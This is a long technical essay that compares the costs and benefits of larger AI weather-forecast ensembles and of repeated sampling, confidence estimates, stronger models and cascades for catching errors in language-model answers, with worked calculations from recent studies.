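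Centres have not usually chosen ensemble sizes this way. ECMWF has run 50 perturbed members since December 1996, though Leutbecher notes that a 1997 paper put the useful maximum at 30. As computers improved, ECMWF used much of the extra power for finer grids. AI models have now reduced the computing needed for each run so much that ensemble size is worth reconsidering.

### What AI ensembles cost

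ECMWF's AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, became operational on 1 July 2025 with 51 members. ECMWF (2025) reports that it uses about a thousandth of the energy of the physics-based ensemble and produces forecasts more than ten times as fast. If the price per member also fell by a factor of a thousand, the best number of members would rise by a factor of about 32, from 50 to roughly 1,600.

However, the AI ensemble uses a 31 km grid and the physics-based ensemble a 9 km grid. If halving the spacing takes eight times the computing, the coarser grid alone could account for a factor of about 40, leaving a factor of about 25 for the change of method. The AI ensemble also relies on the physics-based system for its starting conditions, and ECMWF gives its figure for producing forecasts and doesn't mention training.

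The American figures are easier to interpret. In December 2025 the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the national weather service, introduced a 31-member AI ensemble called AIGEFS. According to Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, it uses about 9% of the computing of the physics-based ensemble at the same resolution, or about one-eleventh as much per run. By the square-root rule, that would justify about 100 members instead of 31. The same source reports that NOAA's single AI forecast uses 0.3% of the computing of a physics-based forecast, but the physics-based forecast runs on a 13 km grid, about half the spacing of the AI model's. The grid can explain a factor of about ten in that comparison. Neither percentage includes the computing used for training.

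*Energy-Aware Earth System Science* (Colfescu, Bracco and colleagues, October 2026), a roadmap for reporting energy use, found no published measurements of the energy used per forecast for any of the weather models it assessed. Its estimates, based on running times and chip power ratings, exclude cooling and other overheads and are accurate only to within a factor of ten or so. For GraphCast, the Google DeepMind model that NOAA adapted, it estimates 0.0011 kilowatt-hours (kWh) for a five-day forecast and 2,900 kWh for training. Spread over a year of four forecasts a day, training adds about 2 kWh to each forecast, or more than 99% of the total.

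This greatly changes the total energy an AI model uses but hardly changes the energy needed for another ensemble member. With GraphCast, making 1,000 runs instead of one would add about 1.1 kWh to each forecast, raising the total from 2.0 to 3.1 kWh. A centre that has already trained its model should base the number of runs only on the energy needed to run it.

Even with training included, AI models appear to use much less energy than physics-based models. Rieutord, Mignon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Energy and carbon footprint considerations for data-driven weather forecasting models* that AI models use 21 to 1,273 times less over a year. That range is too wide to trust any single multiple, and the comparison applies to low-resolution forecasts. Training can still deter small organisations. *Otter Weather* (2026) puts the training time for one single-forecast model at five days on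 an A100, a common AI chip, and for several probabilistic models at more than 20 or 40 days.

Colfescu and colleagues also warn that cheaper forecasts may encourage enough extra use to cancel the savings. This could happen if centres run forecasts more often or find new uses for them. Adding members alone shouldn't cause it if centres follow the square-root rule, because the total cost still falls when each member gets cheaper.

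### Are the cheap members as good?

The calculations so far assume a calibrated model. Suppose instead that unlimited runs would give a share q while the true chance is r. The mean squared error of the estimated probability is then

q(1 − q)/M + (q − r)²

Extra runs reduce only the first term. If the model's probability would settle at 2% and the true chance is 3%, the two terms are equal at 196 members. If the true chance is 4%, they are equal at 49. Past that point, most of the error comes from the model, and the centre would usually do better to correct or replace it than to add runs.

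In a test separate from the Aardvark work, the choice of AI model mattered more than the method of perturbing its starting conditions. In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026) made 50-member ensembles for August 2022 from three models designed to give single forecasts. They perturbed the starting conditions in four ways. Two methods added simple random noise. The other two ran the model itself to find errors that would grow quickly, which took four passes through the model for each member instead of one. The noise worked about as well, so the extra passes brought no clear benefit.

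They also compared how well ensembles of 2 to 50 members distinguished events in the top 1% of the local climate from other weather, five days ahead. For a given number of passes, AIFS ENS, which ECMWF trained to give probabilities, did best on all six variables. The others came close for temperature with 30 members. These results cover a single month, and each smaller ensemble was drawn at random only once from the 50 members, so small differences between sizes mean little. The number of passes is also only a rough measure of computing requirements, since AIFS ENS needs more memory.

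Better ensemble members can add far more value than additional ones. The earlier *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) compared 50 members of GenCast, another Google DeepMind model, with 50 from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 2019. For one-day-ahead forecasts of extreme heat, above the 99.99th percentile of the local climate, GenCast's relative value was 1.9 times that of ECMWF's ensemble for users with a cost-loss ratio of 0.05. In the earlier table, going from 50 members to an unlimited number would raise the value by only about 6% at that ratio, though for a much more common event.

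Physics-based and machine-learning ensembles have both changed since then. In 2023, ECMWF halved the grid spacing of its physics-based ensemble. GenCast is a diffusion model, which starts each time step from random noise and refines it repeatedly. Lang and Magnusson (2025) explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that AIFS ENS needs only one pass per time step and was more accurate than diffusion models in tests. An operator only has to supply a new random seed to get another AIFS ENS member. Google DeepMind has trained a newer model with the same approach as AIFS ENS.

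AIFS ENS beat the physics-based ensemble by up to 25% for conditions well above the ground. It was also better for temperature near the ground and for rain in the first half of the 15-day forecast, but worse for wind near the ground. Its members spread too widely for several variables, which a centre can correct using past forecasts. A more serious weakness for cautious users appeared in April 2025, when Storm Hans brought up to 446 mm of rain in 24 hours to the southern Alps. Both ensembles gave early signs of an extreme event but predicted too little rain, and the AI ensemble underestimated it by more. Lang and Magnusson think the AI ensemble's coarser grid is one likely reason.

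Users who worry about rare events have the most to gain from hundreds of ensemble members, but the case for AI models is weakest for those events. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) reports broad agreement that AI models now have better overall scores, but less clear evidence for extremes. A model trained only on past weather may have to predict something outside its training data, and few studies have tested this.

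AI ensembles can also get the relationship between places wrong. Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, trained a diffusion model to predict weekly sea level at eight places on the US East Coast, 2 to 12 weeks ahead. With 500 members, it predicted sea level at each place better than the historical record did, but it predicted how the places would vary together less well than random draws from that record. A harbour master could use the forecast for one port, but an insurer covering several would get misleading probabilities of simultaneous floods.

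Howard and Barnes tested whether more training data would help, using a simple set of equations that behaves chaotically like the atmosphere. The gap between skill at single points and skill for the whole pattern persisted with up to the equivalent of 170 years of data. When they matched the spread of the ensembles, the ratio of whole-pattern skill to single-point skill was 0.91 for runs of the true equations and 0.75 for the diffusion model. It was lower still for an AI model that makes single forecasts from perturbed starting points. AIGEFS works partly this way, but it also varies the network's weights. These results from sea level and a toy system are a good reason to check a weather ensemble for the same fault before using it for a ship's route or a national power grid, though they don't establish that weather ensembles have it.

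Another option is to combine AI and physics-based members, as NOAA does with 31 of each, which adds about 9% to the computing. Wang and colleagues report that the 62 members together beat either ensemble alone for all major variables, although they forecast hurricane strength less well than the physics-based ensemble. Going from 31 to 62 equally good members would alone improve the Brier score by 1.6%. Any further improvement would have to come from combining models with different faults, but the announcement does not separate the two effects.

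### Thousands of members

*Extremes on Rewind* (Lin, Chien and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier project that used AI models to make 7,424 forecasts from each of 92 days. An event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would appear in about seven of the 7,424 forecasts, whereas a set of 50 would have only a 5% chance of including it at all.

At this size, sampling error is very small. If the model's probability is 2%, the typical sampling error is 0.16 percentage points. If the true probability is 3%, the ensemble will still give an estimate close to 2% every time. Such ensembles are therefore more useful for finding out what a rare event might look like than for determining whether its probability is 2% or 3%.

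Storage also becomes expensive. The forecasts fill about two petabytes, or roughly 3 gigabytes each, even with only 12 variables saved. A centre could calculate the probabilities it needs and delete the individual forecasts, but then users couldn't feed them into their own models of electricity demand or flooding.

Lin and colleagues tried to avoid searching through thousands of forecasts by generating 1,000 sequences of weather that all ended in a chosen extreme, such as the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest. The sequences varied almost as much as ordinary forecasts, but every one began warmer than the real weather had been, and they missed the rapid build-up of heat. Even a realistic set would show only how a disaster could develop, and counting the sequences would not give its probability because they all end in the disaster.

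## What does repeated sampling add for language models?

When a deployer asks a language model the same question several times, most of the benefit comes from the second answer. In tests on three reasoning models, two answers combined with the model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than agreement among eight answers alone. For a business that loses $20 on each error, the second answer is worth roughly 10 cents a query, and the next six together are worth about 3 cents. Repeated sampling will not expose an error that the model makes every time.

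### Turning several answers into one number

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's assistant how long they have to return a coat, and the shop samples ten answers. Seven say 30 days, two say 14 and one says 60. Self-consistency, the share that agree with the most common answer, is 0.7. In free text, "30 days" and "about a month" may be the same answer, so the system has to group the answers by meaning first. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed in 2023, uses the share p_k of answers in every group k, not just the largest. In its simplest version the score is

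semantic entropy = −(sum over groups of p_k × ln p_k)

The entropy is zero when all the answers agree and 2.30 when ten answers all differ. For the coat question, it is 0.80. If the three minority answers had all been different, self-consistency would still be 0.7, but the entropy would rise to 0.94. The entropy is reliable only if the answers are grouped correctly, which *Probabilities Are All You Need* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) describes as difficult because one sentence can belong to several groups.

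Both methods need every answer in full. When Zhu and colleagues tested a small model on questions about medical records, a single answer took 43 tokens on average and the sampling methods took 430. Grouping the answers adds more computation. Checking every pair takes 45 comparisons for ten answers and 190 for twenty, though each comparison is short.

Reasoning models make each sample much more expensive because they write a long chain of reasoning before every answer. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) allowed up to 60,000 tokens per sample in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists output prices of $40 per million tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra and $10 for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. At those prices, a 60,000-token sample costs $2.40 with Astra and $0.60 with Sol.

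### Two answers and a stated confidence

In a March 2026 study, Del and colleagues measured how much each additional sample improves the uncertainty estimate. They tested three mid-sized open models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B) on 17 tasks. The tasks covered mathematics, science (including health, economics and engineering) and the humanities (including law and business). Each model answered every question ten times and stated its confidence each time. They then repeatedly drew one, two, five or eight of the ten answers at random and calculated the AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one.

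They compared self-consistency, stated confidence and a mixture of the two. With several samples, the stated confidence is the average over the answers that match the most common one. The mixture is

combined score = 0.5 × self-consistency + 0.5 × average stated confidence

If two answers agree and have confidences of 90% and 80%, the combined score is 0.925. If they disagree, the system picks one at random. If it picks the one with 90% confidence, the score is 0.70.

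| AUROC, in percent (50 is guessing) | Mathematics | Science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 answer | 71.3 | 73.8 | 68.5 |
| Stated confidence, 8 answers | 81.4 | 78.3 | 72.6 |
| Self-consistency, 2 answers | 70.6 | 66.6 | 63.3 |
| Self-consistency, 8 answers | 79.4 | 75.5 | 71.3 |
| Combined, 2 answers | 84.2 | 80.2 | 74.9 |
| Combined, 5 answers | 86.8 | 81.5 | 76.4 |
| Combined, 8 answers | 88.4 | 82.0 | 77.0 |

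In all three groups of subjects, the combined score from two answers beat either signal alone from eight answers. In science, the second answer added 6.4 points and the next six added 1.8.

Self-consistency does poorly with two answers because it can take only two values, 1 if they agree and 0.5 if they don't. The rescaled AUROC of a yes/no signal equals its hit rate minus its false-alarm rate, so the AUROC of 66.6 in science means that the two answers disagreed 33 percentage points more often when the chosen answer was wrong than when it was right. This disagreement is useful, but self-consistency can't rank the many questions on which the two answers agree, and stated confidence can. Del and colleagues found that almost any weighting of the two signals in the mixture worked about as well as equal weights.

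The average for mathematics overstates the gain. One of its three tasks has only 60 problems, taken from the AIME, an American school competition. Moving from one stated confidence to the two-answer mixture raised the AUROC by 23 points on that task, but by only 7 and 9 points on the other two, which have more than 1,300 questions each. One of the models solved about 96% of the AIME problems, so its AUROC there depends on two or three wrong answers.

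Law was the weakest subject. A single stated confidence scored 57.4, little better than guessing, while the mixture scored 65.4 with two answers and 68.1 with eight. Reviewing a contract differs from answering these multiple-choice questions, but the results suggest that the science figures may not apply to a law firm's work.

The wording of the confidence request also matters. In a separate comparison on the mathematics tasks, simply asking the model for its confidence scored 73.2, against 69.4 for the wording that Del and colleagues used in their main experiments. A deployer should try a few wordings before sampling a second answer, because a better wording adds almost no computing. Having the model reread its reasoning and rate it in a second pass was hardly better than asking once. The best version of this scored 73.8 in mathematics, and in science every version scored lower than simply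 asking.

### What a higher AUROC is worth

AUROC covers every possible threshold, but a deployer uses only one, so converting it into money requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. The usual choice is that the risk scores of right and wrong answers both follow normal distributions with the same variance. If the averages are d standard deviations apart, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A threshold that flags 10% of the right answers lies 1.28 standard deviations above their average, so the hit rate is

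H = Φ(d − 1.28)

For the science subjects, an AUROC of 73.8 gives a d of 0.90 and a hit rate of 35%. The hit rate rises to 47% at an AUROC of 80.2 and to 51% at 82.0.

The online shop from the earlier review example gets 5% wrong answers, pays $2 for a review and loses $20 on an uncorrected error. Each additional error that it catches saves $18, so the second answer saves

0.05 × (0.47 − 0.35) × $18 ≈ $0.10 per query

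The next table repeats the calculation for other subjects, except that the shop now chooses the most profitable threshold for each estimate instead of always flagging 10% of the right answers.

| Savings in cents per query | One stated confidence | Added by the second answer | Added by six more answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 9.2 | 21.7 | 9.3 |
| Science | 12.7 | 10.5 | 3.4 |
| Humanities | 5.9 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
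| Law | 0.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

The best threshold for science is close to a false-alarm rate of 10%, but the best threshold for law is very different. At a 10% rate in law, the two-answer score is worth only 3 cents compared with using no flags. The second answer raises the hit rate from 15% to 24%, which is worth 7 cents compared with using flags based on one answer. But those one-answer flags would cost the shop more in reviews than they saved, so it would be better off with no flags than with them.

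These savings determine how long a second answer can be and still pay for itself. In science, the second answer is worth 10.5 cents, which buys about 2,600 output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra or 10,500 from GPT-6.2 Sol, including reasoning. The next six answers are worth about half a cent each, which buys 140 tokens from Astra or 560 from Sol. Few reasoning models finish within those limits. If the review and the error each cost a tenth as much, the second answer would be worth only a cent, or about 260 tokens from Astra.

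With more than two answers, a deployer can also take a majority vote, which can correct errors as well as flag them. In the science subjects, the models were right 79.1% of the time with one or two answers and 81.0% with eight, so voting removed about 9% of the errors. The same reduction would lower the shop's error rate from 5% to about 4.5%, which is worth up to 9 cents a query, or about 2 cents for each of the six additional answers. The true value would be lower because reviewers would have caught some of those errors anyway. A deployer who samples eight times may therefore gain more from better answers than from better uncertainty estimates.

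The 10-cent figure assumes that scores are normally distributed, that the shop uses the best threshold, and that its reviewers correct every error they see. Real scores aren't normally distributed, since models tend to state round numbers and two answers can only agree or disagree, so the hit rate at a given threshold could differ from the formula's prediction even if the AUROC is right. Finding the best threshold takes past answers that someone has checked.

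The calculation also assumes that the shop's model gets 5% of answers wrong, while the models in the study got 21% of the science answers wrong. At 21%, the shop would review everything if it had no estimate, and the second answer would be worth about 18 cents because it would let the shop skip more reviews. A model with fewer errors might also have a different AUROC, since the errors that remain could be easier or harder to detect. A deployer can only find out by testing its own model on its own questions.

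### Cheaper ways to find errors

The 10 cents is also relative to a single stated confidence, so the second answer is worth less if another method does better than that with one answer.

One possible uncertainty score uses the probability that the model assigned to its own wording. A model gives each token a probability, and multiplying these gives the probability p of the whole answer. The score is −ln p. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, Gemma-7B, an older Google model, correctly named John Quincy Adams as the sixth US president with a probability of 0.455, for a score of 0.79. It wrongly named Russia as the country with the longest coastline with a probability of 0.147, for a score of 1.92.

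Nguyen and colleagues' own method, PRO, uses several of the most probable answers. If the K most probable have probabilities p₁ to p_K, in descending order, the score is

PRO = −ln p_K − (sum over i of pᵢ × ln(pᵢ/p_K))

This is a lower bound on the entropy of all the answers the model might give. K varies by question because the method drops any answer whose probability is below a cut-off chosen with about 100 labelled examples. PRO had an average AUROC of 73.9 over five models and three sets of factual questions, compared with 71.5 for the probability of a single answer and 61.8 for semantic entropy.

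PRO often takes less computing than its rivals because it doesn't group the answers, but it still generates ten of them. By the same conversion as before, raising the AUROC from 71.5 to 73.9 would save the shop about 3 cents a query, or less than half a cent for each of the nine additional answers, so the single-answer probability is better value. Semantic entropy may have scored low partly because of how it was tested. Nguyen and colleagues generated the ten answers with a search designed to find different ones, which handicaps a method that treats disagreement as a sign of error. They also used models from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Falcon families, which are now several generations old.

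Zhu and colleagues' partial-answer method uses the raw scores that a model gives to candidate tokens before turning them into probabilities. It tracks the tokens with the strongest scores and stops once no new token has entered that group for a set number of steps. On Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, the method gave AUROCs of 75.0 to 79.1 on three sets of questions, and reading the whole answer instead made almost no difference.

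| Qwen3.5-4B, AUROC in percent | News articles | Medical records |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten answers | 76.1 | 66.7 |
| Self-consistency, ten answers | 76.6 | 60.1 |
| Strongest token scores, partial answer | 75.0 | 77.0 |

Sampling did slightly better on the news questions and much worse on the medical ones, and it used about ten times as much computing. Stopping early saved another 12% to 25% of the tokens in an answer, but this helps a deployer only if it abandons the answer, because otherwise the model has to write the rest. Most of these answers were under 50 tokens, so the results are weak evidence about answers with thousands of tokens of reasoning. The method failed on the medical questions with an older model, Llama 3.

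Their other estimator, which sees only the question, scored 71.7 on the news questions without generating any tokens. It could help decide where to send a query before any model has answered it.

A probe, a small classifier trained on the language model's internal activity, also takes little computing to run. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, recommend probes as a good compromise between accuracy and computing. They also distinguish the chance that one particular answer is right from how often the model would solve the question if it tried many times. If a model solves a question 60% of the time, a score based only on the question rates every answer at 60%, whether it is right or wrong. A deployer can't use such a score to choose which of the answers to send, but can use it to predict whether more attempts would help. With gpt-oss-20b on a set of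 mathematics problems, the probe predicted the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts with a mean squared error of 0.003. Predictions based on knowing for certain whether one sampled answer was right had an error of 0.044.

*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) deals with questions that have more than one meaning. If someone asks when *The Office* ended, the right answer depends on whether they mean the British or the American series. Earlier methods had a model list the possible meanings, answer each version several times and compare the answers. Nahum and colleagues group the meanings without generating answers and calculate the entropy of the groups, in some versions after asking a model how likely each one is.

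The best version of this method had an average AUROC of 63.3, against 60.9 for the best method that used answers, and needed 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens. On questions about databases, it used about 200 tokens instead of 4,000 to 5,000. These AUROCs measure how well a method detects ambiguous questions, so they are not comparable with the scores for detecting wrong answers. This method would not detect a wrong answer to a clear question. It is most useful to a deployer whose assistant can ask customers what they meant.

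| Method | Generation beyond the first answer | What the deployer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A few tokens | Any model |
| Probability of one answer | None | Token probabilities |
| Partial answer | None | Raw token scores |
| Question only, or a probe | None | A trained classifier; a probe also needs the model's internal activity |
| List of possible meanings | About 140 to 200 tokens | Any model, and a user who can clarify |
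| Two answers with stated confidence | One full answer | Any model |
| PRO or semantic entropy, ten answers | Nine full answers | Token probabilities for PRO, a grouping model for semantic entropy |

A deployer that runs an open model can use all of these methods. It should combine the probability of one answer, which comes at no extra cost, with the stated confidence before paying for a second answer. Del and colleagues did not test that combination, so their study doesn't show how much of the 10 cents would remain. A deployer that rents a model through a company's interface may not be able to see the token probabilities, so the second answer is a stronger option for it.

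### Errors that the model repeats

All the sampling methods assume that a model's wrong answers vary. *UMPIRE* (Lau, Dao and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method for models that handle images, sound and video. The paper explicitly excludes wrong answers that a model gives consistently, for example because of errors in its training data, and gives no figure for how common they are.

If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, ten samples will all give that answer about 60% of the time. More samples would not reveal the error, just as more members would not reveal a fault shared by a whole weather ensemble.

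The AUROC gives a rough upper limit on how common such errors can be. Suppose that a share c of the wrong answers get scores that look just like those of right answers, and that the estimate detects all the other errors. The AUROC is then 1 − c/2, because the estimate has a 50% chance of ranking a right answer and an undetectable error correctly. The best score in science, 82.0, implies that c is at most 36%, and the best score in law, 68.1, implies at most 64%. The real shares are probably lower, since no estimate detects all the other errors. But if c were 36%, flagging 10% of right answers would catch at most 68% of the errors, however many answers were sampled.

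Long reasoning may make the problem worse. Del and colleagues compared long and short reasoning in gpt-oss-20b, using the same total number of tokens. Self-consistency was a markedly worse measure of uncertainty with long reasoning, while stated confidence remained a strong one. This is probably because a reasoning model works through alternatives before it answers, so its final answers vary less even when they are wrong. Finding a repeated error requires information from outside the model, such as a source document, a person or a different model.

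A model can also reduce the number of errors by declining to answer when it lacks the knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures this with factual questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Of the questions that a model fails to get right, the hallucination rate is the share on which it gives a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + not attempted)

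The lowest rate was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort had the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so Fable 5.2 was wrong on about 12% of the questions, or about 57% of those it did not get right. In September, on an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor.

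Of the questions that Fable 5.2 answered either rightly or wrongly, it got about 13% wrong. That is above the shop's 10% threshold for a review, so on questions this hard the shop would have to review every answer unless it had a useful uncertainty estimate. Ordinary customer questions are easier than those in the current version of the test, from which Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. The rates also don't measure how many of its wrong answers a model would repeat, so they can't show how many sampling could catch.

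A model that declines more often leaves fewer errors for sampling to find. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right and has a hallucination rate of 4%. It answers 1.6% of questions wrongly and leaves about 38% without a full answer, so only 2.6% of its full answers are wrong. If the AUROCs were the same as in the science tests, a second sample would be worth about 4 cents per answer to the shop instead of 10.

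## Is the money better spent on a stronger model?

A deployer can also spend the money on reducing errors instead of detecting them. The online shop gets 5% of answers wrong and loses $20 on each error it doesn't correct. A second answer from the same model is worth about 10 cents a query to the shop. A stronger model at the same extra cost is better value if it removes more than about 15% of the errors.

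The 15% comes from the shop's existing flags. A stated confidence catches 35% of its errors and flags 10% of its right answers, so with an error rate of o, reviews and missed errors cost

$13.70 × o + $0.20 × (1 − o)

per query. That is 87.5 cents at an error rate of 5% and 77.4 cents at 4.25%.

### Prices for errors, delay and silence

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, compare models by adding up everything a query costs the deployer:

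expense = computing + (price of delay × delay) + (price of error × error rate) + (price of abstention × share left unanswered)

The price of error is what the deployer would pay to avoid one wrong answer, and it corresponds to the loss L in the cost-loss model. For a hospital that uses a model to write medical notes, Zellinger and Thomson suggest a price of error above $100 and a price of delay of perhaps $1 a minute. A shop might lose only $1 when its search engine makes an error, but it loses customers with every extra tenth of a second of delay.

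Abstaining works like protection in the cost-loss model. Once the model has produced an answer, the deployer should withhold it if the chance that it is wrong exceeds the cost of abstaining divided by the cost of an error. If abstaining costs the shop $1 and an error costs $20, the threshold is 5%.

Zellinger and Thomson estimate the price of error for medical diagnosis from malpractice lawsuits. They multiply the average payout by the chance that a diagnostic error leads to a lawsuit:

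price of error = payout × P(error | lawsuit) × P(lawsuit) / P(error)

= $500,000 × 2/3 × (1/100,000) / (1/100) ≈ $333

The payout is a published mean of $485,348, rounded up, and about two thirds of lawsuits involve a genuine error. A doctor has a 7.4% chance of a claim each year, or one claim every 13.5 years. At three diagnoses an hour, that is about 100,000 diagnoses per claim. Zellinger and Thomson base the 1% error rate on a finding that 1 in 20 adults experiences a diagnostic error each year. They lower that 5% to 1% because an adult may receive several diagnoses. They first give the result as "about $1,000" and later use a range of $100 to $1,000.

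The error rate is the weakest input. A rate of 1% implies about five diagnoses per adult per year. If adults received only one diagnosis per year, the rate would be 5% and the price of error would be $67. The formula also applies the full payout to every lawsuit. If only one in four lawsuits ended in a payment, the price would be $83. The 7.4% figure includes claims of every kind, including those about surgery.

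The formula also leaves out harm to patients, a larger omission with the opposite effect. Its inputs imply that one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a lawsuit, and it assigns no cost to the other 1,499. If the average error also costs the patient $1,000 in further treatment and lost work, a hospital that cares about this harm should use $1,333 per error instead of $333. The $333 is an estimate of a doctor's legal exposure, and courts may treat a hospital's software differently.

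### Reasoning models on hard mathematics

Zellinger and Thomson tested six models on 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. The three reasoning models made far fewer errors than the other three, which included Llama 3.3 70B (24.0% wrong) and GPT-4.1 (22.0% wrong). A companion paper, *Fail Fast, or Ask* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025), gives average costs and times for the remaining four models. The last three columns of the table add the cost of errors at three different prices, with no charge for delay.

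| Model | Errors | Computing | Time | Expense, error = $0.01 | Error = $1 | Error = $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.6% | 0.36 cents | 12 s | 0.7 cents | 31 cents | $6.12 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 5.8% | 7.9 cents | 90 s | 8.0 cents | 14 cents | $1.24 |
| OpenAI o3 (reasoning) | 3.8% | 1.9 cents | 68 s | 1.9 cents | 5.7 cents | $0.78 |
| Qwen3 235B (reasoning) | 2.8% | 0.95 cents | 126 s | 1.0 cents | 3.8 cents | $0.57 |

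When delay is free, a stronger model is worth its extra cost if

price of error > (difference in computing cost) / (difference in error rate)

For Qwen3 against Llama 3.1 405B, this is 0.59 cents divided by 0.278, or about 2 cents.

*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* gives two thresholds for reasoning models, $0.01 and $0.20. The second is the price at which the average reasoning model overtakes the average non-reasoning one on questions of medium difficulty. *White Elephants and Cash Cows* (Zellinger, 2026), a thesis that includes the same experiments, gives $0.14 for the hardest questions. DeepSeek R1 raises both figures, because on the hardest questions it accounts for almost three quarters of the combined cost of the three reasoning models.

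The $0.01 figure appears only in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, without a calculation. It probably comes from a chart of the best individual model at each price of error, where the price rises tenfold at each step. Llama 3.3 70B was the cheapest model, and the published averages imply that Qwen3 overtakes it at a price of error between $0.03 and $0.045. The chart would therefore show Llama as the best model at $0.01 and Qwen3 as better than Llama at $0.10.

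The same steps would explain why the paper gives both $10 and $100 as the threshold when delay costs $10 a minute. Based on the averages, the switch from Llama 3.3 70B to o3 comes at about $50. So delay can matter far more than computing, but only when a minute of waiting is worth as much as a minute of a highly paid professional's time.

When delay costs nothing, all the thresholds are very low. A mistake that makes a worker repeat a five-minute task costs more than 20 cents at any wage above $2.40 an hour.

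*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different measure, the expected cost of generating one correct answer, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed. Llama 3.1 405B looks better on this measure, at 0.52 cents against 0.98 cents for Qwen3. But the measure assumes that someone can recognise a correct answer and discard the others at no cost. Zellinger and Thomson also object that repeated attempts at the same question are not independent, so a model may never solve a question it has failed. The measure suits tasks where software can test each answer automatically. It gives the wrong ranking when wrong answers reach customers, because at $1 an error Llama costs eight times as much as Qwen3.

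### One large model against a cascade

A cascade is a compromise between a cheap model and a stronger, more expensive one. The cheap model answers first, and queries with a high uncertainty estimate then go to the stronger model.

Zellinger and Thomson built three cascades, pairing Qwen3 as the large model with each of the non-reasoning models as the small one. They asked the small model whether its own answer was correct and used the probability it assigned to "yes" as its confidence. They chose the confidence threshold on 250 questions and tested the cascades on another 250. When delay cost nothing, Qwen3 alone generally did better than a cascade once an error cost more than $0.10. That figure rose to $10 when delay cost 50 cents a minute, and to $1,000 when it cost $10 a minute.

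The threshold is low partly because Qwen3 cost only 0.95 cents a question, which is the most a cascade could save on computing. If an error costs $20, one additional error in 2,100 questions cancels that saving.

One cascade was an exception. Llama 3.1 405B made the most errors of all six models on its own, yet as the small model it gave better results than Qwen3 alone in most combinations of prices, including some with errors at $10,000. The formula for a cascade's error rate shows how this can happen. Let D be 1 when the small model passes a query on and 0 when it doesn't, and let p be the share it passes on. Then

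e(cascade) = (1 − p) × e(small) + p × e(large) + Cov(D, large model wrong) − Cov(D, small model wrong)

The first two terms are the error rate if the small model passed queries on at random. Each covariance measures how much more often D coincides with an error than it would by chance.

Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, the small model gets 300 wrong and the large one 30, and the small model passes 400 to the large one. If those 400 were chosen at random, the cascade would get 19.2% wrong. If they instead include 280 of the small model's errors, the covariance between passing a question on and the small model being wrong is 0.28 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.16. If they also include 20 of the large model's errors, the covariance for the large model is 0.02 − 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.008. The error rate is then 19.2% + 0.8% − 16% = 4.0%. With 295 of the small model's errors and the same 20 of the large model's,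 the rate would be 2.5%. This is lower than the large model's own 3% because the cascade would keep the small model's right answers on some questions that the large one gets wrong.

Of the three models, Llama 3.1 405B had the highest covariance between declining to answer a question and being wrong, so it was the best at detecting its own errors. For a small model in a cascade, this ability can matter more than accuracy.

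However, the results at $10,000 per error depend on only a few questions. One more error in 250 questions would add $40 to the average expense per question, while the cascade could save at most about $21, even with delay priced at $10 a minute. So where the cascade won, it must have made no more errors than Qwen3, which would make about seven at its usual rate. Llama 3.1 405B also graded all the answers, which may have made its self-assessment look better. Zellinger and Thomson expect this effect to be limited because the grader could see the correct answer.

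Cascades also save less time than a simple average suggests, because the small model passes on the difficult questions, and reasoning models take longer over those. In *Fail Fast, or Ask*, Llama 3.1 405B handled 60% of queries before they reached DeepSeek R1, in a system that sent up to 20% of queries to a human. This cut computing costs by 46% and delay by 37%, but average accuracy on the queries the models answered fell from 96% to 91%. If delay has no monetary cost, saving 3.6 cents per answer is worth five more errors per 100 answers only if an error costs less than about 70 cents.

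### Later tests and current prices

*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026), a more recent test with eight models and five sets of questions on mathematics, programming and general knowledge, is more favourable to cascades. At a given average budget, the best two-model cascade was 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model within that budget. Allowing a third model added at most 0.43 points and usually nothing. Most of the confidence scores came from the probabilities of the generated tokens, so they needed no additional answers.

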